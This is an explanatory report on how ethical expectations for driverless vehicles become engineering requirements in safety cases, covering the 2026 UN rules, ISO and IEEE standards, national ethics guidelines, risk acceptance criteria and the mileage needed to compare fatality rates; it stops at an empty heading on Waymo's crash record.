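# How ethical requirements become engineering requirements in autonomous vehicle safety cases

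## What a safety case is and who requires one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has required operators of offshore oil and gas platforms to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Developers of driverless vehicles now write them too, and in June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules made the safety case the core of its first regulations for such vehicles.

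Those regulations rest on an ethical expectation that few people would dispute: a driverless vehicle should drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Engineers cannot measure care directly, so they test for something that a careful driver would do. In one common test, a second car cuts in ahead of the vehicle on a closed track, at a set speed and distance, and the vehicle passes if it brakes without a collision. A pass is worth having, but the test does not measure other things that careful drivers do. They might notice the other car drifting and ease off before it cuts in, and they would slow down beside parked cars near a school and make way for an ambulance. This difference between what people expect and what the requirement tests is the translation gap, and it can arise at every step between a moral expectation and an approved vehicle.

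The gap has practical consequences. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to developers that it had found a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

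### Terms and a worked example

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. The driving task covers steering, accelerating, slowing down, lighting and signalling (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), along with the moment-to-moment decisions behind them, but not the choice of destination. The stated conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, weather, speeds and times in which the ADS is meant to work. A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, without snow. The safety case holds only inside the ODD, so a developer who wants to add motorways has to extend the safety case first.

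A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle standing across the exit of a fire station. A requirement is a statement of what the system must do, in terms that someone can check. A claim is a statement in the safety case that needs support from narrower claims or from evidence, such as test results, analyses and driving records. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. With invented figures, one small branch of a safety case might run as follows:

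- Claim: within its ODD, the vehicle does not hold up an ambulance approaching from behind.
- Narrower claim: the ADS recognises the ambulance at a distance of at least 150 metres and then clears the lane within 8 seconds.
- Argument: an ambulance that closes at 15 metres per second needs 10 seconds to cover 150 metres, so the lane is clear before it arrives.
- Evidence: timed track tests of the pull-over manoeuvre, and recordings of real approaches showing the distance at which the ADS recognised each ambulance.

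The second line is also a requirement that engineers can build to. A reviewer can also see where the reasoning is weak. For example, an ambulance closing at 20 metres per second would arrive in 7.5 seconds, half a second too early, so the developer needs a further claim about how fast ambulances travel in that city. Omissions are harder to spot. For example, a firefighter who has laid a hose across the street needs the vehicle to stay back, and pulling over promptly would not help her. A developer combines many such branches into a full safety case, usually under a top claim that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. That claim presupposes that someone has decided how much risk is acceptable.

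### The standards

Several standards help developers decide which branches they need. Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by faults in electronics or software, such as a brake controller that stops responding. Hazards can also arise from the limits of a system that works as designed, and ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these. For example, a working camera may still fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, and engineers would not find that hazard by looking for broken parts. They call such a limit a functional insufficiency. NHTSA used the same term in its July letter, where it rejected the idea that the problems at emergency scenes were rare edge cases.

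UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product has to address, but it sets no driving tests or pass marks. It first appeared in 2020 and reached a third edition in 2023.

The most recent of the four is ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), which replaced a technical report from 2020. It covers the whole life of an ADS, in which a developer defines the driving feature, sets acceptance criteria for risk, derives safety requirements from them, designs and verifies the system, validates it, and then monitors it in operation. Unlike the 2020 report, it contains requirements, including a clause on the acceptance criteria. ISO did not impose a number, and its worked examples of criteria are in an informative annex, so the ethical decision remains with the developer or the regulator.

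ISO/TS 5083 also covers safety measures outside the ADS, including training for users and instructions for first responders. In the ambulance example, street safety would then depend partly on whether a fire crew had learned how to deal with a driverless vehicle in its way. A safety case that relies on this needs evidence about the crew as well as the car.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, adopted identical rules for self-driving cars under two treaties, in separate votes. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks, while Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition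 but includes the United States, Canada and China. Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including those three, the European Union and Japan, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). Neither regulation covers driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

The rules have four main parts.

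The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which auditors examine. It consists of the organisation, responsibilities and processes the manufacturer uses to find and control risks over the whole life of the ADS. This part concerns the company more than the car, on the reasoning that a good argument about the current software is of little use if nobody checks later versions.

The manufacturer must write a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence for each automated driving system (ADS). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that, under the 1958 agreement, an approval authority reviews it. The safety case must cover ordinary driving, critical situations and failures. It must also show that the ADS obeys traffic rules, reacts properly to emergency vehicles, avoids unreasonable disruption to traffic and reaches a safe stop when it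 cannot continue.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its test environments are credible. This takes substantial work for simulation. If the simulated siren is easier to detect than a real one, for example, even a million simulated ambulance approaches are weak evidence of how the vehicle will respond to a real ambulance.

After release, the manufacturer monitors the fleet and reports to the authorities. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) described three layers of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Each vehicle carries a data recorder so investigators can reconstruct what the ADS did.

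Even the definitions in such a text involve ethical choices. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' records, the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. But some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the question was postponed to a later meeting.

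### Why the rules rely on argument

Vehicle regulation has traditionally relied on fixed tests. In March 2026, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the new drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026).

A fixed test can measure how quickly a vehicle stops, but it can't establish that an automated driving system brakes appropriately on the road. The US brake standard sets required stopping distances. When NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to adapt that standard to vehicles without pedals, it kept the distances. It added that whether the brakes come on appropriately in a given situation is "an independent question relating to Automated Driving System (ADS) performance" (quoted in Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026). A short list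 of test cases can't answer that question, because roads, weather and human behaviour combine in too many ways, and a developer who knows the list in advance can tune the system to it.

Vehicles also differ, so a test that suits a motorway lorry has little bearing on a shuttle in a city centre, and a software update or a larger ODD can make last year's result obsolete. NHTSA has met this problem in its exemptions for vehicles that do not comply with existing standards. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) concludes that a single set of conditions for a vehicle's whole lifespan is often impractical because the capabilities of an ADS change so much. The European Union had come to a similar view in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. It kept performance tests but, citing the complexity of the systems, also required manufacturers to document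 that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks.

This flexibility gives manufacturers discretion. A proposed amendment to the UN guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, and no single approach would count as better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with quite different ideas of what such a driver would do. Consumer Reports argued that the comparison is a sound foundation but insufficient without objective criteria that let a regulator check whether a vehicle meets it. This criticism is fair, and the proposed guidance would not address it.

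The drafting also left simpler gaps. In a paper of 30 September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. At the same meeting, Japan raised a harder problem with some newer "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Japan noted that outsiders have limited insight into how such a model reaches a decision, that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. In the ambulance example, there might be no separate recognition step to test, and the developer would then have to support the top claim in some other way. The working group's next session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, has safety-case provisions and end-to-end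 systems on its agenda.

### Where the rules apply

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a start date about a month after the June vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. The GTR has been on the 1998 agreement's register since the day of the vote, but it binds nobody directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin a domestic process to adopt some or all of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

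China has moved fastest among the countries outside the 1958 agreement. Its national standard, GB 44721:2026, is mandatory. The government announced its new safety rules for autonomous vehicles on 4 August 2026, and they take effect on 1 July 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to ensure that their systems can match the safety of human drivers. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the national regulation would build on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. China may therefore allow less discretion than the UN text in some areas.

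The United States voted for the GTR but has no federal rule that requires a safety case. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in mainly through investigations and recalls once the vehicles are on the road. In May 2026, after crashes in Texas, it opened an investigation into how competently the developer Avride's ADS changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and stationary objects. Under the UN rules, a manufacturer would have to argue that its ADS was competent at these tasks before approval.

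NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADS in March 2026 and expects it to lead to one or more federal safety standards. By law, such standards must be practicable and "stated in objective terms", with test procedures that let manufacturers ensure their vehicles comply. A safety case seems unlikely to meet that condition on its own, because its strength depends partly on the reviewer's judgement. The agency could require a safety case that covers certain topics, but that would be a much weaker requirement than a convincing argument.

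On 26 June, two days after the vote in Geneva, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the previous administration had proposed. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would take part, and safety advocates had thought a voluntary scheme too weak. The agency is now preparing new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, still pending in Congress in June 2026, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specific to automated vehicles.

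Consumer Reports has urged that any American safety-case rule include independent assessment by the agency or by outside experts. Without it, a manufacturer certifying its own vehicles would both write the argument and decide whether it was good enough.

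## Stating ethical expectations so that engineers can use them

The top claim of a safety case, that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, gives an engineer little guidance on what to build. Behind it are more specific expectations, such as whom the vehicle should protect, how it should drive near a school, and what the company owes to people it has injured. Since 2017 a German government commission, a European expert group, ISO and the British government have each written down such expectations, some of which are much easier for engineers to use than others.

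### Four statements of what people expect

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated and connected driving, chaired by a former constitutional court judge. Its *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017) contains 20 rules. Under these rules, the vehicle should drive defensively, anticipate trouble and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. If harm is unavoidable, it should accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to a person. Other rules limit how it may choose between people.

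A European Commission expert group followed with 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), each assigned to manufacturers and operators, policymakers or researchers. The group was also stricter about what counts as an improvement. It said that no category of road user should face more risk than under a benchmark based on conventional driving, and that a developer may not offset extra injuries with cleaner air or less congestion. The condition applies to each new model or update, so a release that fails it is unacceptable even if the fleet's average is good. The group left the benchmark to be agreed later.

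ISO 39003, published in July 2023, is the most cautious of the four. It lists ethical aspects that designers should consider, but according to ISO (2023) it sets no requirements for the outcome of an ethical decision and offers no guidance on method. In *Case Study 3*, Dorn, a member of the committee that drafted it, describes it as a set of guidelines against which designers could choose to certify themselves. The standard applies only to vehicles at level 5, the top of the usual scale of automation. These vehicles can drive on any road in any conditions, so a robotaxi confined to one city falls outside the standard's formal scope.

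The British text will have the most direct legal effect. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its ten principles cover obeying traffic law, keeping control, anticipating hazards, adapting to road and weather, being predictable, improving safety for everyone, dealing safely with other road users and with emergency services, staying within design limits, and suiting the territory. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but chose behaviours, which an examiner can look for before approval. It rejected the target partly because small early deployments would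 not supply enough data and crash figures arrive after the approval decision.

### What an engineer can test

The four texts mix very different kinds of duties. The table sorts a selection of them by kind and gives the number of the rule, recommendation or principle each comes from.

| Text | Testable on the vehicle | Binds the organisation | Matter of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | Reach a safe condition without human help (19); avoid abrupt handovers to the driver (17) | Keep observing and improving vehicles already delivered (11) | License automated driving only if it reduces harm overall (2); teach its proper use in driving lessons (20) |
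| EU, 2020 | Give more room to road users who suffer disproportionate harm (5) | Tell users why the company collects their data (7); explain what happened after a crash (18) | Revise traffic rules (4); set up fair compensation (20) |
| ISO 39003, 2023 | Nothing specific | Consider the listed ethical aspects during design | Which outcomes are desirable |
| UK draft, 2026 | Follow traffic law (1); respond to emergency services (8); stay within design limits (9) | Use comparison data from similar places and from sober, attentive drivers (10) | How much extra risk to one group is "disproportionate" (6) |

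Each column needs different evidence. A track test can show that a car reaches a safe stop, but it takes audits and records to show that the company will still be looking for faults three years later. The developer has no evidence to gather for the last column until somebody makes a decision.

Some expectations apply to both companies and policymakers. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) separated their advice for the two groups in *AI4People*, but acknowledged that the line is not always clear. For example, the number of seconds a driver gets to take back control is easy to measure, but they found no agreement on what it should be. They therefore asked each company to document and justify its own figure, and asked policymakers to set a standard. Until policymakers do, a test can confirm only that the car gives as much warning as its maker chose.

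### From values to requirements: IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a process for turning values into system requirements. It doesn't prescribe particular values or set pass marks. The following simplified example shows how a developer might apply it to a robotaxi that often approaches a pedestrian crossing where a van parked just before the crossing hides anyone about to step out.

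1. The developer describes how the vehicle will operate and identifies the stakeholders, meaning everyone it affects, whether or not they will ever ride in it. Here they include passengers, people on foot, drivers behind, local residents and the council that allows parking there.
2. The team works with stakeholders to find out which values are at stake. The standard has it consider the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties that people hold to be important. A pedestrian might raise safety and being able to cross without fear. A passenger might raise journey time and the danger of a fall under hard braking.
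3. The team groups and ranks these values, and senior management commits itself to the result.
4. For each value, the team writes ethical value requirements. One might be that the vehicle approaches a hidden crossing slowly enough not to injure a person who steps out. Some concern the organisation, for example a duty to review every near miss at a crossing.
5. Engineers derive system requirements that they can build and check. For instance, when its sensors cannot see the whole crossing, the vehicle goes no faster than the speed from which it can stop before reaching it.

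The developer keeps records throughout, so an outsider can trace the speed limit in step 5 back to the pedestrian in step 2. The outsider can then ask why a value that people raised at the start has no requirement at the end.

The IEEE 7000 process resembles value sensitive design, an older approach that brings human values into technical work from the start. *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) uses that approach to derive requirements for a driverless family car. Both methods are better at finding values than at settling conflicts between them. In IEEE 7000 the company ranks the values, so a developer that puts journey time above pedestrians' peace of mind may still have followed every step.

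### An assurance case for ethics

A regulator would want an argument as well as a trail of records. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, proposed in 2019 that developers write an ethics assurance case, built in the same way as a safety case. They adapted its four principles from British defence safety standards:

- The developer defines ethics requirements suited to the vehicle's development and operation.
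- The intent of those requirements survives as engineers break them down into smaller ones.
- The vehicle and its developers satisfy the requirements, with evidence to show it.
- The vehicle stays safe, and the developer finds and deals with any new behaviour that conflicts with the requirements.

The principle about intent most directly addresses the gap between ethical and engineering requirements. A car might meet every low-level requirement at the crossing and still frighten people away from using it, and this principle would give a reviewer grounds to object.

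Menon and Alexander also separate engineering ethics from implemented ethics. Engineering ethics is the professional conduct of the developers, including honesty, rigour and respect for the law. Implemented ethics is the set of values built into the vehicle's behaviour, especially how it balances one risk against another. An honest and careful team can still build a car that passes too close to cyclists, so the team's conduct is no evidence that the car will behave ethically. But dishonest conduct would undermine all the other evidence, which is why serious concerns about the developers can stop the project in the first of the framework's seven phases.

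In the next phase, the developer identifies the norms of the place where the vehicle will drive, that is, what people there would expect of an automated vehicle, which may differ from how human drivers behave. The developer then writes the ethics requirements, builds the vehicle to them, and verifies the result, returning to the requirements if the vehicle fails. After release, the developer watches for new behaviour. If a conflict arises, the developer returns to the norms, because the vehicle may have met a situation nobody had considered. The last phase is withdrawal from service.

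The most useful part of the framework is the risk profile, a written statement of how a design trades one risk against another. British law requires developers to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, and several designs can meet that test while putting different people at risk. For example, a more sensitive object detector misses fewer pedestrians but makes the car brake more often for objects that are not there, which endangers the people in the car and behind it.

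Two basic profiles come from earlier work by Menon and other colleagues. Under fairness in improvement, the developer tries to reduce every risk by the same amount. Under fairness in outcome, it tries to bring every risk down to the same level. Suppose, with invented figures, that pedestrians in a district suffer eight serious injuries a year and car occupants four, and that the developer can prevent four in total. Under fairness in improvement, it prevents two in each group, leaving six pedestrian injuries and two occupant injuries. Under fairness in outcome, it prevents four pedestrian injuries, leaving four injuries in each group. Both designs leave eight injuries, so a safety case that reported only the total would not show the difference between them.

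Risks of equal size can differ in other ways that may matter to a developer. Menon and Alexander suggest recording who is exposed, what causes the risk, and how far away and how much later the harm occurs. For instance, a collision hurts people on the spot, while a traffic jam that the vehicle causes may delay an ambulance several streets away.

Menon and Alexander had not yet tried the framework on a real vehicle, and they left a fuller catalogue of risk profiles to future work. The framework also doesn't determine which profile is right. It assumes compliance with human rights law and calls for behaviour that fits local norms, but a developer could favour its passengers within those limits and still write a coherent case. Menon and Alexander argue that such a developer should have to disclose this preference to pedestrians as well as passengers. That seems a real improvement on present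 practice, in which the preference can stay hidden in the design.

### The hidden crossing in numbers

At the crossing, the developer has to choose a speed. A car that travels at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate *a* covers a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before it stops. If a pedestrian may appear at distance *d*, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

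*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to calculate speed limits beside parked vehicles. Suppose the pedestrian may appear 15 metres ahead and the car reacts in 0.5 seconds. If the car brakes hard, at 6 m/s², it can stop in time from about 39 km/h. If it brakes more gently, at 3 m/s², it can stop in time from about 29 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues note that the achievable braking can fall below 1 m/s² in winter, which would lower the limit to 18 km/h or less.

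The formula is physics, and engineers can measure the reaction time and braking performance it uses. The choice between 39 and 29 km/h is ethical because it decides who bears the risk when conditions are worse than planned. A car approaching at 39 km/h will hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h if the road allows braking at only 3 m/s². Driving at 29 km/h avoids this and adds about 1.6 seconds to a 50-metre approach. Even on a dry road, relying on hard braking shifts some risk to standing passengers and the driver behind.

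Deciding which pedestrian to plan for involves a similar choice. The European and consumer tests that Graubohm and colleagues reviewed use a pedestrian moving at 5 km/h, but even young children can run twice as fast. Engineers can measure how fast children run, but whether every car should slow down for a child who is probably not there is a value judgement.

The delay can be much longer than 1.6 seconds. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a narrow street in which a vehicle had to pass three parked recreational vehicles with 32.5 centimetres to spare. They assumed a pedestrian at walking pace, a one-second reaction and braking at 6.5 m/s². The trip took 16.8 seconds with no allowance for hidden people and 29.1 seconds with the speed rule. Under extremely pessimistic assumptions it took 76 seconds, and the calculated speed limit fell below one centimetre per second. The street was deliberately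 difficult, and wider spacing or better-placed sensors would shorten the delay. But the moderate assumptions still left some collisions possible, and the researchers concluded that developers should not decide alone which ones to accept. They also suggested changing the street so that nobody can step out unseen right beside the traffic.

Engineers can also design the car's controller to balance these considerations. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) at Stanford University derived a speed controller for a hidden crossing from the values of safety, legality and mobility. They tested it on a real vehicle on a closed course. The controller used a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when part of the situation is out of sight.

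*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a simulation in which the values in such a system were expressed as points. The car earned 100 points for reaching the end of the road, lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and lost 5 for driving faster than 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) when it could not see whether anyone was crossing. This controller proved too cautious. It slowed to about 2 m/s, crept up behind a parked vehicle and ended too close to steer around it. A simpler controller, which slowed in proportion to how much of the road it could not see, sped up again too soon and narrowly missed a hidden pedestrian.

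Each of those numbers is an ethical judgement, though few outsiders would recognise it as one. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that such design choices matter far more morally than the much-discussed dilemma of whom a car should hit. The type of mathematics matters too. In her thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) likens fixed rules to duty-based ethics and adjustable penalties to ethics based on consequences. If "Never go faster than you can stop" is a fixed rule, no saving of time can justify breaking it, but if breaking it only carries a penalty of 5 points, the car will do so whenever the calculated benefit is greater.

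### How expectations get lost

Vague words in ethical principles often reach the safety case unchanged. Under the British draft, vehicles should be "considerate" around pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people, but a tester would not know what to measure. In the department's own research, members of the public found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. General words are useful in a statement of principles because they cover situations that nobody has listed. They become a problem in the safety case when each manufacturer supplies its own definition, as with the UN's competent and careful driver.

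A car can also meet a precise number without driving carefully. The EU's 2022 rules require "risk minimising behaviour" around hidden pedestrians without describing it. Graubohm and colleagues report that the rules also require a car to shed at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. In the example above, a car approaching at 44 km/h and braking hard would meet that requirement and still hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. An engineer working only to the number would have no reason to make the car slow down before a pedestrian appears, as a careful driver would.

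Other values are omitted because they are hard to measure. Thornton's published scores contain no term for fear, so failing to yield incurs the same penalty whether the car misses the pedestrian by three metres or thirty centimetres. They also list no separate penalty for hitting the pedestrian. The British draft leaves out explainability and passenger wellbeing on the grounds that they belong in other parts of the regulatory system. That is reasonable as long as those parts do cover them, and a developer could record in the safety case where each omitted value is covered. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes extending the operational design domain, which currently sets only functional limits, to include ethical and social ones.

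Finally, developers may never consult the people who bear the risk. Menon and Alexander cite British research in which potential customers wanted the car to put its passengers' safety first, and a Singaporean study in which the people most likely to benefit were also more willing to accept the risks. A developer that surveys only its market will probably get similar answers. Public bodies can also overlook the people at risk. The German commission's 14 members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the country's largest motoring club and a consumer representative, but nobody listed as representing pedestrians, cyclists or disabled people. The British department held six public workshops in three places and let anyone comment on its draft. At the crossing, a developer could start by consulting the people who use it on foot, including those who cross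 slowly.

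## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A car can still injure someone at a crossing even if its developer has carefully consulted the people who use the crossing, so somebody has to decide how much of that risk may remain. In a safety case, this decision is expressed as an acceptance criterion, the threshold that evidence must meet before a risk counts as acceptable.

### Five criteria and the moral views behind them

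Developers usually start from one of five general criteria. Three are older than driverless cars. "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British safety law, "globalement au moins aussi bon" (GAMAB, "overall at least as good") from French railways, and minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) from German railways.

| Criterion | Decision rule | Moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Risk with the ADS < risk with human drivers | Total harm should fall |
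| GAMAB | Risk of the new system ≤ risk of the equivalent existing one | New technology may not undo safety already achieved |
| ALARP | Add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes | Whoever creates a risk owes others a reasonable effort to reduce it |
| MEM | A person's added risk of death ≤ 1 in 100,000 per year | No one should bear much more than the background risk of living |
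| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk that society would judge unacceptable | Shared moral standards set the limit |

Developers usually state positive risk balance in terms of deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting major and minor injuries, using crash rates from the same kind of roads, and checking whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

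BMW used a version with several injury levels for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. As Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, the system has to satisfy

*k* × *λ*(system) < *λ*(human)

separately for injuries that are light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. Here *λ* is the number of injuries per hour of driving, and *k* is a safety factor greater than 1. In their illustrative figures, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. With *k* = 2, the system would have to cause fewer than 75. Because each level has its own limit, the developer can't offset extra deaths with fewer bruises. The comparison leaves out collisions that other people cause and the system cannot prevent, so someone also has to judge what was preventable.

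To turn this criterion into a requirement, the developer divides the permitted risk among hazardous situations. For a sudden event, Werling and colleagues calculate the injury rate by multiplying the rate of the event by the probabilities that the system responds wrongly, that a collision follows, and that the collision injures someone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer allows cut-ins to cause one severe injury per billion hours. Suppose also that a dangerous cut-in happens once every ten hours, half of all failures to brake end in a collision, and one collision in 500 injures someone severely. The system may then fail to brake in at most one dangerous cut-in out of 100,000. Engineers can test against that figure, but its accuracy depends on the other three estimates.

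GAMAB resembles positive risk balance but gets stricter as technology improves. Once robotaxis are the existing system, a new one that is only safer than human drivers no longer passes. ALARP can also reject a car that is safer than human drivers, if it lacks an available improvement whose cost is not "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a better sensor would cost £5 million across a fleet and prevent one death, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the developer has to spend up to £6 million, so it must fit the sensor.

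MEM starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, that of older children, which railway engineers put at 2 in 10,000 per year. A new technology may add at most 5% to that rate, or 1 death in 100,000 people per year. Human driving would far exceed this limit. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, which is nearly 11 in 100,000 in a population of about 340 million. An ADS that did all the country's driving would need to cut deaths by about 90% to meet the limit. A small fleet could meet it while driving worse than people do, because each person would rarely encounter one of its cars.

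The ISO standards use the absence of unreasonable risk as their criterion. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by society's moral concepts and gives no numerical limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as adopted, instead treats the overall risk to occupants and other road users within the ODD as unreasonable if it is higher than with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations".

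This definition is easier for a regulator to work with, but it is also narrower. In the European sense, a car with a known and easily corrected fault has no unreasonable risk as long as it does no worse overall than a human driver. "Overall" also allows gains in one person's safety to offset losses in another's, and the definition does not specify whether the human driver is sober. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers even the ISO version too weak. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), he writes that in practice it means a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled. He compares this to choosing food because it is not poisonous, when people want something edible.

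### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Any criterion that compares death rates needs a great deal of driving, because deaths are rare per mile. Suppose a fleet has a probability *F* of a death in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*nF*). That chance falls to 5% when *nF* is about 3. A fleet that has driven *n* miles without a death can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its true rate is below

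3 / *n*

To show that it matches a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US figure for 2024, a fleet needs to drive 250 million miles without a death. At NHTSA's estimate for 2025, 1.10, it needs about 273 million. Kalra and Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

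The result depends heavily on which human drivers the fleet has to match. In Massachusetts, where the 2025 rate was 0.57, the fleet would need about 526 million miles, while in New Mexico, at 1.59, it would need 189 million. Sober drivers are also a harder standard to match. According to a figure Kalra and Paddock cite, 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol. Without those crashes, the national rate would be around 0.65, and the requirement would rise to about 460 million miles.

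The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12.

A single death makes the test much harder to pass, because the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and the fleet then needs about 431 million miles at the 2025 rate. Even a fleet that causes 80% fewer deaths than human drivers has a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 273 million miles.

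Small improvements are even harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show that it causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same formula, showing a 10% improvement would take about 51 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters for large safety improvements, because a fleet might then have only one or two deaths. The problem does not affect the calculation for a fleet with no deaths, which uses the binomial distribution.

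A more basic objection is that the calculation assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who has reworked the problem points out that developers take many precautions before release. On this view, it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had.

Werling and colleagues show how much testing a developer can avoid by using knowledge of the car's design. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. If their failures are independent, the probability that the whole system misses a pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times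 as many encounters. But the smaller test is sufficient only if the failures are independent, and the developer has to defend that assumption, because fog or an unusual posture might make two sensors miss a pedestrian at once.

### Waymo's crash record

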